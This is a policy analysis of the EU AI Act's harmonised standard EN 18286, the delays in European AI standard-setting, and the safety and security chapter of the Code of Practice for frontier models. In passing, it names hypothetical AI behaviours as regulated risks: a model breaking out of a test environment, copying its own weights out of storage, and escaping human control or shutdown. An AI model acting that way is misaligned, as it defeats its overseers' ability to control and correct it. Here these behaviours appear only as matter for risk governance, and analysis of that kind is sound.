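4. It completes validation before the system goes on the market, and keeps the technical documentation current.
5. After release, it controls changes, checks its suppliers, monitors the system and reports serious incidents.

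Post-market monitoring lasts from when the system goes on the market or into service until nobody uses it any more. The provider must actively gather information from logs, complaints and the organisations that use the system. If a risk turns out to be unacceptable, the provider must act on it. Some problems are visible only to the customer. For example, a hospital may notice that a diagnostic tool does badly on scans from a new machine. For such problems, the provider's instructions must include monitoring requirements where these are necessary to reduce risk.

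A serious incident is one in which the system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report incidents involving critical infrastructure within two days, deaths within ten and other serious incidents within fifteen. It must report once it has established a causal link to the system or considers one reasonably plausible. The first report may be incomplete.

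Clause 10 requires reviews of the management system at planned intervals and whenever an incident investigation finds the system inadequate. Some of the draft's provisions are weaker than their counterparts in ISO/IEC 42001. The draft does not require internal audits, and mentions them only among the sources that a management review should consider. It makes a channel for staff to report concerns optional. It also only recommends consulting people who may be affected, so an auditor could not record a nonconformity against a provider that consulted nobody.

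### How far the coverage extends

Annex ZA of a harmonised standard matches the standard's clauses to provisions of the law, and so determines where the presumption of conformity applies. The table lists the matches in the October 2025 draft.

| Provision of the AI Act | Subject | Clauses of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Technical documentation, ready before release and kept current | 8.7.1 |
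| Article 17(1), first sentence | A documented quality management system | 4.1–4.4, 5.1, 5.3 |
| 17(1)(a) | Strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4, 9.3.1–9.3.3 |
| 17(1)(b) | Design and design control | 8.3.1, 8.3.2 |
| 17(1)(c) and (d) | Quality control, testing and validation | 8.4 |
| 17(1)(e) | Technical specifications and standards used | 4.4 |
| 17(1)(f) | Data management | 8.5 |
| 17(1)(g) | Risk management | 8.1, if the risk management system complies with Article 9 |
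| 17(1)(h) | Post-market monitoring | 9.4 |
| 17(1)(i) | Serious incident reporting | 9.5 |
| 17(1)(j) | Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 |
| 17(1)(k) | Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 |
| 17(1)(l) | Resources and security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 |
| 17(1)(m) | Accountability of management and staff | 5.3 |
| 17(2) | Proportionality to the provider's size | Not covered |

The draft also listed Article 72, on post-market monitoring, as covered. It had no row for Article 17(3), which lets companies build these procedures into a quality system they already run under other EU laws, or for Article 17(4), which has special rules for banks and other financial institutions. The presumption therefore does not extend to Article 17(2) to (4). This gap matters little, because these paragraphs mostly adjust how the duty applies to particular companies.

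The row on risk management matters much more, because a provider gets the presumption for Article 17(1)(g) only if its risk management system already complies with Article 9, and EN 18286 does not establish whether it does. EN 18286 also requires a procedure for identifying and meeting the other essential requirements, including those on data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, but following that procedure creates no presumption that the AI system satisfies them.

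### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

European standards bodies can adopt an international standard, adapt one or write their own. ISO/IEC 42001 existed before the AI Act became law, and adopting it would have been quicker than writing a new standard. Smith reports that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully align with the final text of the Act, and the committee wrote a separate standard. CEN and CENELEC were still drafting later that year, when Bassani and Sanchez of the Commission's Joint Research Centre and their colleagues published a brief on harmonised standards.

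The most basic difference between the standards is that ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's management of AI, while EN 18286 applies to a defined set of AI systems and whether each complies with the law. In *EN 18286*, slides from the certification company BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compare ISO/IEC 42001 with the duties in Article 17. They find nothing in it corresponding to the compliance strategy, the reporting of serious incidents or communication with authorities. For post-market monitoring, they find only a requirement that the organisation evaluate its own performance. BSI sells certification to both standards and benefits if customers want both, but the texts support the comparison. A company could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without having a procedure for reporting a death caused by its product to an authority, unless it had identified that legal duty itself.

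Even where the subjects overlap, the freedom to choose controls was an obstacle. Smith notes that a harmonised standard may not leave decisions to the provider's arbitrary choice, and gives selecting controls from the ISO/IEC 42001 list as an example. If a company could exclude the control on data and still conform, it would be presumed to meet a legal requirement it might have ignored. "Arbitrary" may be harsh, though, since the company has to justify each exclusion.

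The correspondence table in EN 18286 (Annex D in the draft, Annex C in the published edition) shows how the standard currently relates to ISO/IEC 42001. The clauses on scope, leadership, planning, support and evaluation have counterparts in ISO/IEC 42001. The draft lists none for the compliance strategy in 4.4 or for the whole of clause 9, which includes monitoring and incident reporting. Clause 8 corresponds to the ISO/IEC 42001 clause on operation but is far more detailed. The draft describes its rules on management commitment, quality policy and objectives as modified versions of those in ISO/IEC 42001, and one passage on documenting corrective action is identical.

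A developer that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would therefore have much of the management layer in place, but would still have to add nearly everything that concerns a particular product. The table matches only headings, so it is not evidence that a developer conforming to one clause also conforms to its counterpart.

### Frontier developers and the word "provider"

EN 18286 is for organisations that provide AI systems and is "primarily intended" for those placing high-risk systems on the market or putting them into service, according to the published scope statement listed by the Estonian standards body (EVS, 2026). The October 2025 draft did not include the sentence about high-risk systems. It addressed providers of any size, nature or location and used the AI Act's definition of "provider", which includes companies that develop general-purpose AI models. A frontier developer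 could reasonably have concluded from the draft that the standard applied to its models.

The committee ruled out that reading in a second note to the definition, which Naderi and colleagues cite from the final draft. The note restricts "provider" to providers of high-risk AI systems, so a company that provides only a general-purpose model is not a "provider" under the definition. This follows the Act, which imposes Article 17 on providers of high-risk systems and deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter. A model alone is also not a system under the Act, because it needs further components, such as a user interface, before anyone can use it.

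A frontier developer would still come under the standard's scope in several situations:

- It sells a system under its own name for a use that the Act classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants.
- It builds such a system for its own use in the EU. Putting a system into service includes in-house use, so a developer whose model screens applicants for its Dublin office could be a provider.
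- It promotes a general assistant for a high-risk use. A system's intended purpose depends partly on sales material and instructions, so an advertisement aimed at recruiters could matter as much as the design.
- It takes another company's system and changes its purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.
- It makes an AI safety component for a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

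In each case the quality management system only has to cover the high-risk system. An auditor examining the Dublin hiring tool would ask whether it treats applicants fairly, whether a person can overrule it, and what happens when it fails. The underlying model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon has no obvious bearing on those questions. The developer could also leave its next model, still in training, out of scope.

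More often, another company will be the provider. A start-up that builds hiring software on a frontier model has to control the supplied model through its own quality management system and decide what verification the model needs. It might ask the developer for test records. But EN 18286 binds the start-up rather than the developer, and a small customer is unlikely to get much from one of the largest AI companies beyond what the contract and the law already require.

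The definitions are broad enough to cover catastrophic risk. Harm includes injury to health and damage to property or the environment, risk management has to consider foreseeable misuse, and a disease outbreak that killed thousands would be a serious incident. A high-risk system that posed such a danger would need controls against it. But the incident rules would not cover several events that safety frameworks treat as warnings. If a thief copied a model's weights, a model broke out of a test environment without hurting anyone, or a pre-release test produced a dangerous score, no reportable harm would have occurred.

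#### Voluntary use

A frontier developer can apply EN 18286 to models that the standard does not cover. Naderi and colleagues examined how its clauses would apply to a provider without high-risk systems. By their count, an auditor could fully assess about 47% of the clauses, another 37% would need reinterpretation, and the remaining 16%, the regulatory core, would lose their content. They conclude that such a company could use the standard as a management tool but not to demonstrate conformity with the law. They warn that certified "quality" is nearly meaningless unless the company clearly declares what it is measured against.

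A developer could also declare its safety framework to be the set of requirements and apply clause 8 to it, which may be more valuable than the legal use. A promise to test for biological weapons capability would then have to be complete, unambiguous and verifiable. "We aim to apply sufficient safeguards" would be too vague to qualify. The test plan would have to state an acceptance limit and reproducible conditions, and the developer would have to finish validation before release. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires verification criteria but is much less exact about their form.

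The result would carry no presumption of conformity, and the developer would again be choosing its own requirements.

### The companion standards

EN 18286 is the central standard in a group of standards, each meant to cover a different part of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July, and it was the first standard in support of the Act to appear. The risk management standard was still a draft that month, which the Slovenian standards body, SIST, issued as *AI Risk Management* (2026). SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), on cybersecurity, is also a draft.

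| Standard | Subject | Article of the Act | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias, in support of the dataset standard | 10 | In preparation, October 2025 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | Draft, July 2026 |
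| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft, 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Methods for logging | Supports 12 | Draft awaiting a vote, late 2025 |

"prEN" marks a draft European standard. Two further standards, on evaluating language processing and computer vision systems, are meant to supply test methods. They could eventually interest frontier developers, since a language model's accuracy is hard to measure consistently, but accuracy at a language task is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities.

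Clause 8.1 of EN 18286 requires a risk management system that complies with the law and gives prEN 18228 as one way to build it. Until that standard is finished and cited, an auditor can use the draft as a guide but has to judge the provider's risk management against the general wording of Article 9, and two auditors may well reach different conclusions. The provider has to show by other means that it complies with Article 9, and the presumption for risk management under Article 17 depends on that.

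### Suitability for an auditor's opinion

As with ISO/IEC 42001, an accountant would start by presuming that the criteria are suitable, and here the Commission has also reviewed the text against the law. The presumption looks sound for the conclusion "this provider's quality management system meets Article 17(1) for these high-risk systems". The criteria are almost bound to be relevant, since Annex ZA links them to the duties in question. They are also nearly complete for that purpose, though risk management remains the main gap until the companion standard is available.

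The requirements of EN 18286 should also be more reliable audit criteria than those of ISO/IEC 42001, because two auditors can easily agree whether a provider reported a death within ten days or finished validation before release. They can also check test results against a stated acceptance limit, such as a provider's rule that its hiring tool may rank equally qualified men and women no more than two points apart on average. Whether two points is strict enough is harder to agree on, because EN 18286 requires a limit without setting one. But the provider has to derive the limit from legal requirements and its risk assessment, so an auditor has more grounds for challenging it than under ISO/IEC 42001, where the company sets its own risk criteria. EN 18286 also keeps requirements for the provider separate from rules for assessors, as ISO/IEC recommends to drafters.

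Neutrality is harder for outsiders to judge. The provider cannot leave out inconvenient controls, which removes one source of bias. Smith notes that seventeen organisations with partner or liaison status in the committee, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the network of national equality bodies, could comment on the draft. On 27 November 2026, however, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how the standards bodies do this work. Poor transparency makes bias harder to rule out, though it does not make a text biased.

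Auditors should be able to understand EN 18286 because it defines its terms and numbers its requirements. Members of the public have to buy the text, then look up provisions of the Act and unfinished standards to learn what some clauses require. They could also mistake the presumption of conformity for a finding that a product is safe.

EN 18286 is not relevant enough to support an opinion on whether a frontier developer keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. An auditor could examine every high-risk system that the developer provides, find no nonconformity, and still learn almost nothing about its most capable model. The standard is also incomplete. It has no rules for research staff who use an unreleased model, and it has the same gaps as ISO/IEC 42001 on capability thresholds, conditions for stopping and the security of model weights. The companion standard on cybersecurity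 might help with the security of model weights, but only for high-risk systems.

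## The record of delay in European AI standard-setting

EN 18286 does not cover frontier models, but CEN and CENELEC could write a European standard that does. The best evidence on whether it would arrive in time to be useful is how long their current AI standards have taken.

The two bodies gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. The table's events up to June 2025 come mostly from *Standard Setting*, an overview by Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022, last updated in July 2025). The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

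| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | JTC 21 starts work, two months after the Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission adopts its first request, with delivery due on 30 April 2025 |
| 12 July 2024 | The Official Journal publishes the final AI Act |
| 30 April 2025 | The standards bodies miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request and sets a new deadline of 31 August 2025 |
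| 31 August 2025 | The standards bodies miss the new deadline |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt a fast-track procedure |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes effect as a harmonised standard |

(In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the approval of EN 18286 dates from June, not July.)

Missing the first deadline had no automatic consequences, because the request stayed in force. Missing the second, in August 2025, is weak evidence about the committee's performance, because that deadline was never realistic. The standards bodies had already told reporters in April 2025 that some of the work would run into 2026.

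In August 2024 the committee's chair expected to finish by the end of 2025, but by October 2025 the target for the key standards was the last quarter of 2026. The expected finish had moved back by about a year in fourteen months, so the committee was hardly any closer to it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated by its research service in October 2026, shows one harmonised standard published and the rest still under development.

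EN 18286 took almost 41 months to go from the Commission's first request to citation. The committee took about 29 months to have a draft ready for public comment. The comment period, revision and adoption took another eight or nine months, and the Commission's review and citation took three. Most of the time went into writing the draft, which matters for judging attempts to speed up the process.

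### Why drafting was slow

Smith, who has followed the committee's work closely, attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources, the need for consensus and the novelty of the Commission's request.

CEN and CENELEC had a large task from the start because the European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, from data quality to cybersecurity. According to Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, their committee has hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and nobody in the standards community has seen a larger or more inclusive one. CEN and CENELEC don't pay these experts. The Commission offers some support through a fellowship programme for digital standards, which has distributed over €7 million among more than 900 people, or roughly €8,000 each. Not all of this money went to work on AI.

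Consensus is slow because so many people can delay a draft. The experts in a working group have to agree on it before it can go to "enquiry", when national standards bodies vote and comment. Pouget and colleagues note that countries often ask for opposite changes, and that very negative comments can force the experts to rewrite large parts of the text and hold a second enquiry. A working group can also end a dispute by leaving out the controversial material, even if the standard then covers less than the Commission requested. This would be a particular danger in a standard for frontier models, because participants would probably dispute capability thresholds and conditions for stopping the most.

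The novelty of the subject made it difficult to borrow from existing standards. European committees normally build on international standards where they can, but the European Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, partly because its approach to risk had "foundational differences" from the AI Act's. In February 2025, less than three months before the first deadline, about a dozen Commission officials and researchers reviewed all the drafts. They found basic problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

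European standards have also been late outside AI. Smith lists delays under the EU's rules on medical devices, radio equipment and machinery, and a cement standard whose revision has taken more than a decade. These examples make it harder to blame the delay in AI standards on AI alone, but Smith chose them because they were late, so they do not show how often European standards arrive on time.

### The fast-track decision

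In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure for the AI standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. If the enquiry produced a positive result, CEN and CENELEC could also skip the second, formal vote that normally follows and publish the standard, leaving any comments for its next version.

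One objection is that this sacrifices agreement for speed. Smith described heated debates among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance, and saw a tension between meeting the legal deadline and producing technically sound standards with broad support.

The formal vote also gives the experts a reason to take earlier comments seriously, because a national body whose comment they reject can vote against the final text. Without the vote, a national body that approves of a draft overall but has found a serious flaw in one clause may have to wait for the next edition to get it fixed.

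CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary. They said they had consulted the organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Every draft would still go to the working groups, and the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. Work on the next version would start immediately after publication.

This reply answers well the worry that a small group would write the standards in private, since everyone would still see the drafts and could comment. It is less convincing about what happens to the comments, because a company could gain a presumption of conformity from a clause that several countries had already criticised, unless the Commission noticed the problem in its own review before citing the standard.

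This does not seem to have harmed EN 18286 much. Its text, including the definition of "provider", changed between the October 2025 draft and publication, so the committee evidently did not leave every correction for a later edition. The standard also came out earlier than some people expected. In *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*, Prickett had told compliance managers to prepare for publication by the end of 2026. The six delayed drafts, much of which the small group is writing, will be a harder test of the procedure.

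### How the delay changed the law

The AI Act's rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, when the only finished standard, EN 18286, had not yet been cited in the Official Journal. Article 41 of the Act allows the European Commission to fill such a gap by adopting common specifications. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, although it could issue guidance. According to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, the Commission also missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

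The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for AI systems in listed areas by sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council decided on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules were originally due to apply.

In the preamble, the European Union gives the delayed standards as one reason for the postponement, along with missing guidance and common specifications, and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. The late standards were clearly an important part of the case for postponement, but given the other reasons, it is not possible to say that they alone caused it or that it would not have happened if the committee had been on time.

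The Commission had proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support. The final law uses fixed dates instead, so further delays in the committee will not automatically delay the law again. But the preamble adds to the standards bodies' workload by calling on the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together.

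Postponing the legal duties helps companies that would otherwise have had no agreed way to show they met them, but it doesn't help a government or insurer that wants to know now whether a frontier developer's safeguards are adequate.

### The missing request for general-purpose models

None of the standards in progress is for general-purpose AI models. The Commission would first have to request harmonised standards for such models, and MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission was holding back a request to test the Code of Practice first.

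The Commission had still not issued a request in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool similar to harmonised standards, but acknowledges that only standards bring a presumption of conformity. The Digital Omnibus confirms that codes of practice do not bring this presumption.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. If nobody yet knows which safeguards work, a standard written today could lock in poor practice for years, whereas a future committee could build on experience with the Code. Smith's point about novelty applies more strongly to safeguards than to quality management, which companies in other industries have practised for decades.

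Work on the standard has not formally begun. If the Commission made a request in January 2027 and the standard took as long as EN 18286, the Official Journal would cite it in the middle of 2030. If it took half as long, the citation would come in autumn 2028. These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, but even the faster case leaves almost two years without a harmonised standard.

CEN and CENELEC can develop standards on their own initiative, without waiting for the Commission. JTC 21 started work almost two years before the Commission's first formal request. A standard drafted this way would carry no presumption of conformity unless the Commission later requested and cited it, but an auditor could still use it as criteria.

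### The complaint about transparency

Who writes a standard affects whether outsiders should trust it as audit criteria. Under ISAE 3000, a recognised body's criteria are presumed suitable only if the body follows a transparent due process. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, questioned JTC 21's transparency in a complaint.

The group complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the committee and that the Commission had failed to ensure openness and accountability. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also wanted consultants to disclose which clients they represented.

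The European Commission replied that it did not hold information on the experts' affiliations. The committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or employer. The Commission accepted that the public has a right to see harmonised standards once the Official Journal cites them, because they then form part of EU law, but argued that this right does not extend to drafts and minutes.

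The Commission responded to the charge of industry dominance by citing a March 2025 questionnaire, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. It added that companies are the main users of the standards and have technical knowledge the work requires. It also noted that the organisation representing small businesses leads the working group on quality and risk management.

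The questionnaire is some evidence against the complaint but does not settle it. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, which the complainant wanted them to disclose. A count of experts also does not show who wrote most of the text. An employee whose company pays for the time can usually attend more meetings than a volunteer from a small charity.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied at first. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest might also require releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

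The inquiry ended with a decision dated 25 November 2026, which the Ombudsman announced two days later. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that Anjinho found no maladministration. Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of their standards before approval was meaningful. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

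The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, since CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and doesn't establish that the committee's membership was balanced. Balance may not matter much for EN 18286, because the Act determines most of what the standard has to cover. It would matter more in a standard for frontier models, because only a handful of companies train them and those companies' staff have much of the relevant expertise. Under the present rules, an outsider could not check how many of these staff had helped write the requirements for their own employers.

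### Standards and the pace of model releases

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two months before the Commission's first request, and GPT-5 in August 2025, the month of the second missed deadline. From May 2024 to August 2025 it released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, about one major model every five months. At that pace, a developer would release eight models between the request for EN 18286 and its citation.

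Delay matters more for test methods than for process requirements. A requirement to finish testing before release applies to the eighth model as well as it did to the first, but a test method written in 2023 would probably not have specified how much computation a model may use on each answer, which became a major influence on test scores once o1 appeared. A committee that expects drafting to take years has good reason to keep to general processes. Pouget and colleagues already doubted that the experts could set numerical limits for high-risk AI like those for lead in food, because the field is too varied and lacks decades of experience. Slow drafting therefore tends to produce the kind of standard least useful for judging catastrophic risk.

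A later standard could take less time than EN 18286 did. The committee that wrote EN 18286 was new, and for its first three years the law it was writing for was not final. The standard was adopted exactly two years after the Act was published. A committee working on frontier models would start with a finished law and an existing Code, and might have one standard to write rather than ten areas to cover.

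EN 18286 was the first standard in its group to be ready, so its development time probably understates how long a typical AI standard takes. It could also draw on long experience with quality management, while no comparable body of practice exists for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. A frontier standard would probably take somewhat less than 41 months if it mainly described processes, and perhaps longer if it set thresholds and test methods.

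One case can't support a more precise estimate than that. It does show that a Commission request and a deadline do not ensure delivery, and that anyone who needs criteria for an audit in 2027 should not plan on having a harmonised standard for frontier models.

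## The safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice

Until a harmonised standard for frontier models exists, the nearest European substitute is the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice. The chapter, written by independent experts, sets out ten commitments in 40 pages and is free to read (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). When the chapter came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

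The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, while the Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models. The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies that build on those models. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the buildings that house them. The chapter describes one way to meet these requirements.

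The chapter covers AI models, whereas EN 18286 covers AI systems. A provider still has to consider the tools, software and computing power that people could foreseeably combine with its model.

### From the framework to the release decision

The Code's Commitment 1 requires each signatory to have a Safety and Security Framework. In this document, the developer explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will need as risk rises, who is responsible, and how it will update the framework. The developer also names "trigger points", such as an amount of computing power used in training, at which it runs quick tests. It must complete internal approvals of the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model.

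Commitment 1 makes it harder for a developer to change its framework quietly. The developer in the earlier example, which deletes a rule on outside testing in February and releases a model without those tests in March, would have to record how and why it changed the framework. It would also have to give the full text within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. At least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to doubt the framework, the developer must review whether the framework is adequate and list any failures to follow it. The Code lets a developer loosen a rule, but the new version must still be "at least state-of-the-art". An auditor who thought the February change reckless could therefore cite a specific clause, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not clearly provide.

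The next step is to identify risks. Commitment 2 names four that every signatory must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each risk it finds. It can't leave out biological weapons by choosing unrelated objectives.

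Commitment 3 requires the developer to analyse the scenarios. It must gather background information, test the model, work out how harm could come about, and estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The rules on testing are among the most detailed in the chapter. Results must be reproducible, and testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. Asking the model a few plain questions would not be enough if a determined user could retrain it or give it better tools. The rules on estimating risk are much looser, and the Code accepts a single word such as "moderate" as an estimate.

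Under Commitment 4, the developer may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

### Risk tiers and forecasts

The developer makes most of these decisions using risk tiers, which are levels of risk defined by what a model can do. In the biology example, a model might reach tier 1 if it explains textbook material on pathogens, tier 2 if it gives a novice substantial help in the laboratory, and tier 3 if it helps an expert make something more dangerous than anything known. The Code requires tiers for all four named risks. They must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. A developer whose model had reached tier 3 would therefore have to define a tier 4.

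The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to judge acceptability and why this keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model's abilities, those abilities improve after the assessment, or people find ways around the safeguards. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code gives no figure.

An auditor could record a clear nonconformity if a developer released a model it had rated unacceptable, or never determined whether the model was acceptable. If the developer had rated the model acceptable using lenient criteria, the auditor would have to challenge the developer's justification. That is harder, but possible because the Code requires a justification.

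The developer must also forecast in its framework when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. For example, a developer might write in January 2027 that it expects its first tier 3 model between July 2027 and the end of 2028. An auditor couldn't verify this in advance, but could examine whether the assumptions were reasonable, as ISO recommends for statements about the future. If the developer had a tier 3 model in May 2027, the forecast would be wrong, but this wouldn't prove that the developer had broken the Code.

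Forecasts may matter most for preparation, because Commitment 4 also applies when risks are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable". A developer that expected to reach tier 3 within months but had not started on the safeguards for that tier would struggle to explain the delay.

### Safeguards, reports and records

If the risk is too high, the developer turns to Commitments 5 and 6. Commitment 5 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", meaning they still work when people try to trick or retrain the model. The Code gives examples, including filters, training the model to refuse, and releasing it to vetted users first, but requires none of them.

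Commitment 6, on security, is much more exact. The developer names the attackers its security must withstand, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The glossary describes the outsiders as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and good attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. The developer must also plan for foreign intelligence services only if they count as "other expected threat actors". An appendix lists measures such as a register of every device that holds the model's weights, 256-bit encryption, and a check at least every six months on who may access the weights. A developer may use an alternative measure if it achieves the same objective.

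The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. As open models improve, the exemption will cover more of a developer's older models.

Under Commitment 7, the developer records the results in a Safety and Security Model Report, where it also explains why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples could help an auditor notice, for example, that a test scored the model's refusals as lack of knowledge. The developer must update the report when something materially undermines the report's reasoning and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its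 most capable models.

The AI Office normally gets the report by the time of release. If it believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The model could then be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees all the evidence.

Commitment 8 requires the developer to assign responsibility for the work, provide staff, money and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. Measure 8.1 divides the responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Unusually, the measure describes arrangements that count as fulfilling it, as long as they are appropriate to the developer's risks. Under these arrangements, for example, a board committee oversees risk management, and the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development.

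Commitment 9 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadlines for disrupted infrastructure, deaths and other serious harm match those in EN 18286. The Code adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, which include theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of storage. Developers do not have to report near misses separately, but a near miss can require them to reassess their framework or update their Model Report.

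Commitment 10 requires the developer to keep technical documentation for at least ten years after release and to be able to show the AI Office its key decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods. The developer has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. An auditor with access to the company would have plenty of evidence, but a customer might see very little of it.

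### Outside evaluators

Before a model is released, the Code requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test it in addition to the developer's own teams. After release, the developer must give "an adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' written reasoning where available.

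Evaluators need enough time as well as access, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. The developer may not retaliate against post-release evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The Code allows two exceptions to testing before release. One is for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model and whose test scores are no higher, apart from negligible differences. A model released before July 2025 can be the reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code, provided the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think it unacceptable. A frontier developer's most capable new model would rarely qualify for this exception.

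The other exception applies if the developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty. An exception like this is probably necessary, because few outsiders know both how to test a frontier model and how someone might make a biological weapon. But a developer that offered poor terms could also benefit from it, so an auditor should read the call, the applications and the reasons for rejecting them.

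"Independent" would need interpretation too. An evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. One paid project presumably doesn't create dependence, but a small firm that earned 60% of its income from one developer would be a difficult case, and the Code sets no limit on that share.

Evaluators test the model but do not have to check whether the developer follows the rest of its framework. The Code requires outside assurance of the developer's processes only "as appropriate", so a signatory could conclude that it needs no external audit.

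### What the Code fixes and what the provider decides

The Code leaves many of the same decisions to the company as ISO/IEC 42001 does, but it sets narrower limits on how the company makes them.

| Subject | Fixed by the Code | Decided by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four risks that every provider must assess | Further risks and the scenarios for each |
| Risk tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, with at least one not yet reached | The level of each tier and the level at which risk becomes unacceptable |
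| Forecasts | A justified estimate for each risk with tiers | The dates, method and assumptions |
| Testing | A full assessment before release, with strong efforts to draw out the model's abilities | The tests and the trigger points for quick checks |
| Outside evaluators | Independence, qualifications and types of access | Which evaluators, and how many |
| Safety mitigations | Robustness against deliberate attack | The safeguards and how often they may fail |
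| Security | A minimum attacker and a list of measures | Whether to defend against states, and any alternative measures |
| Stopping | No further development, release or use while risk is unacceptable | Whether the risk is unacceptable |
| Incidents | Deadlines and contents of reports | The corrective action |

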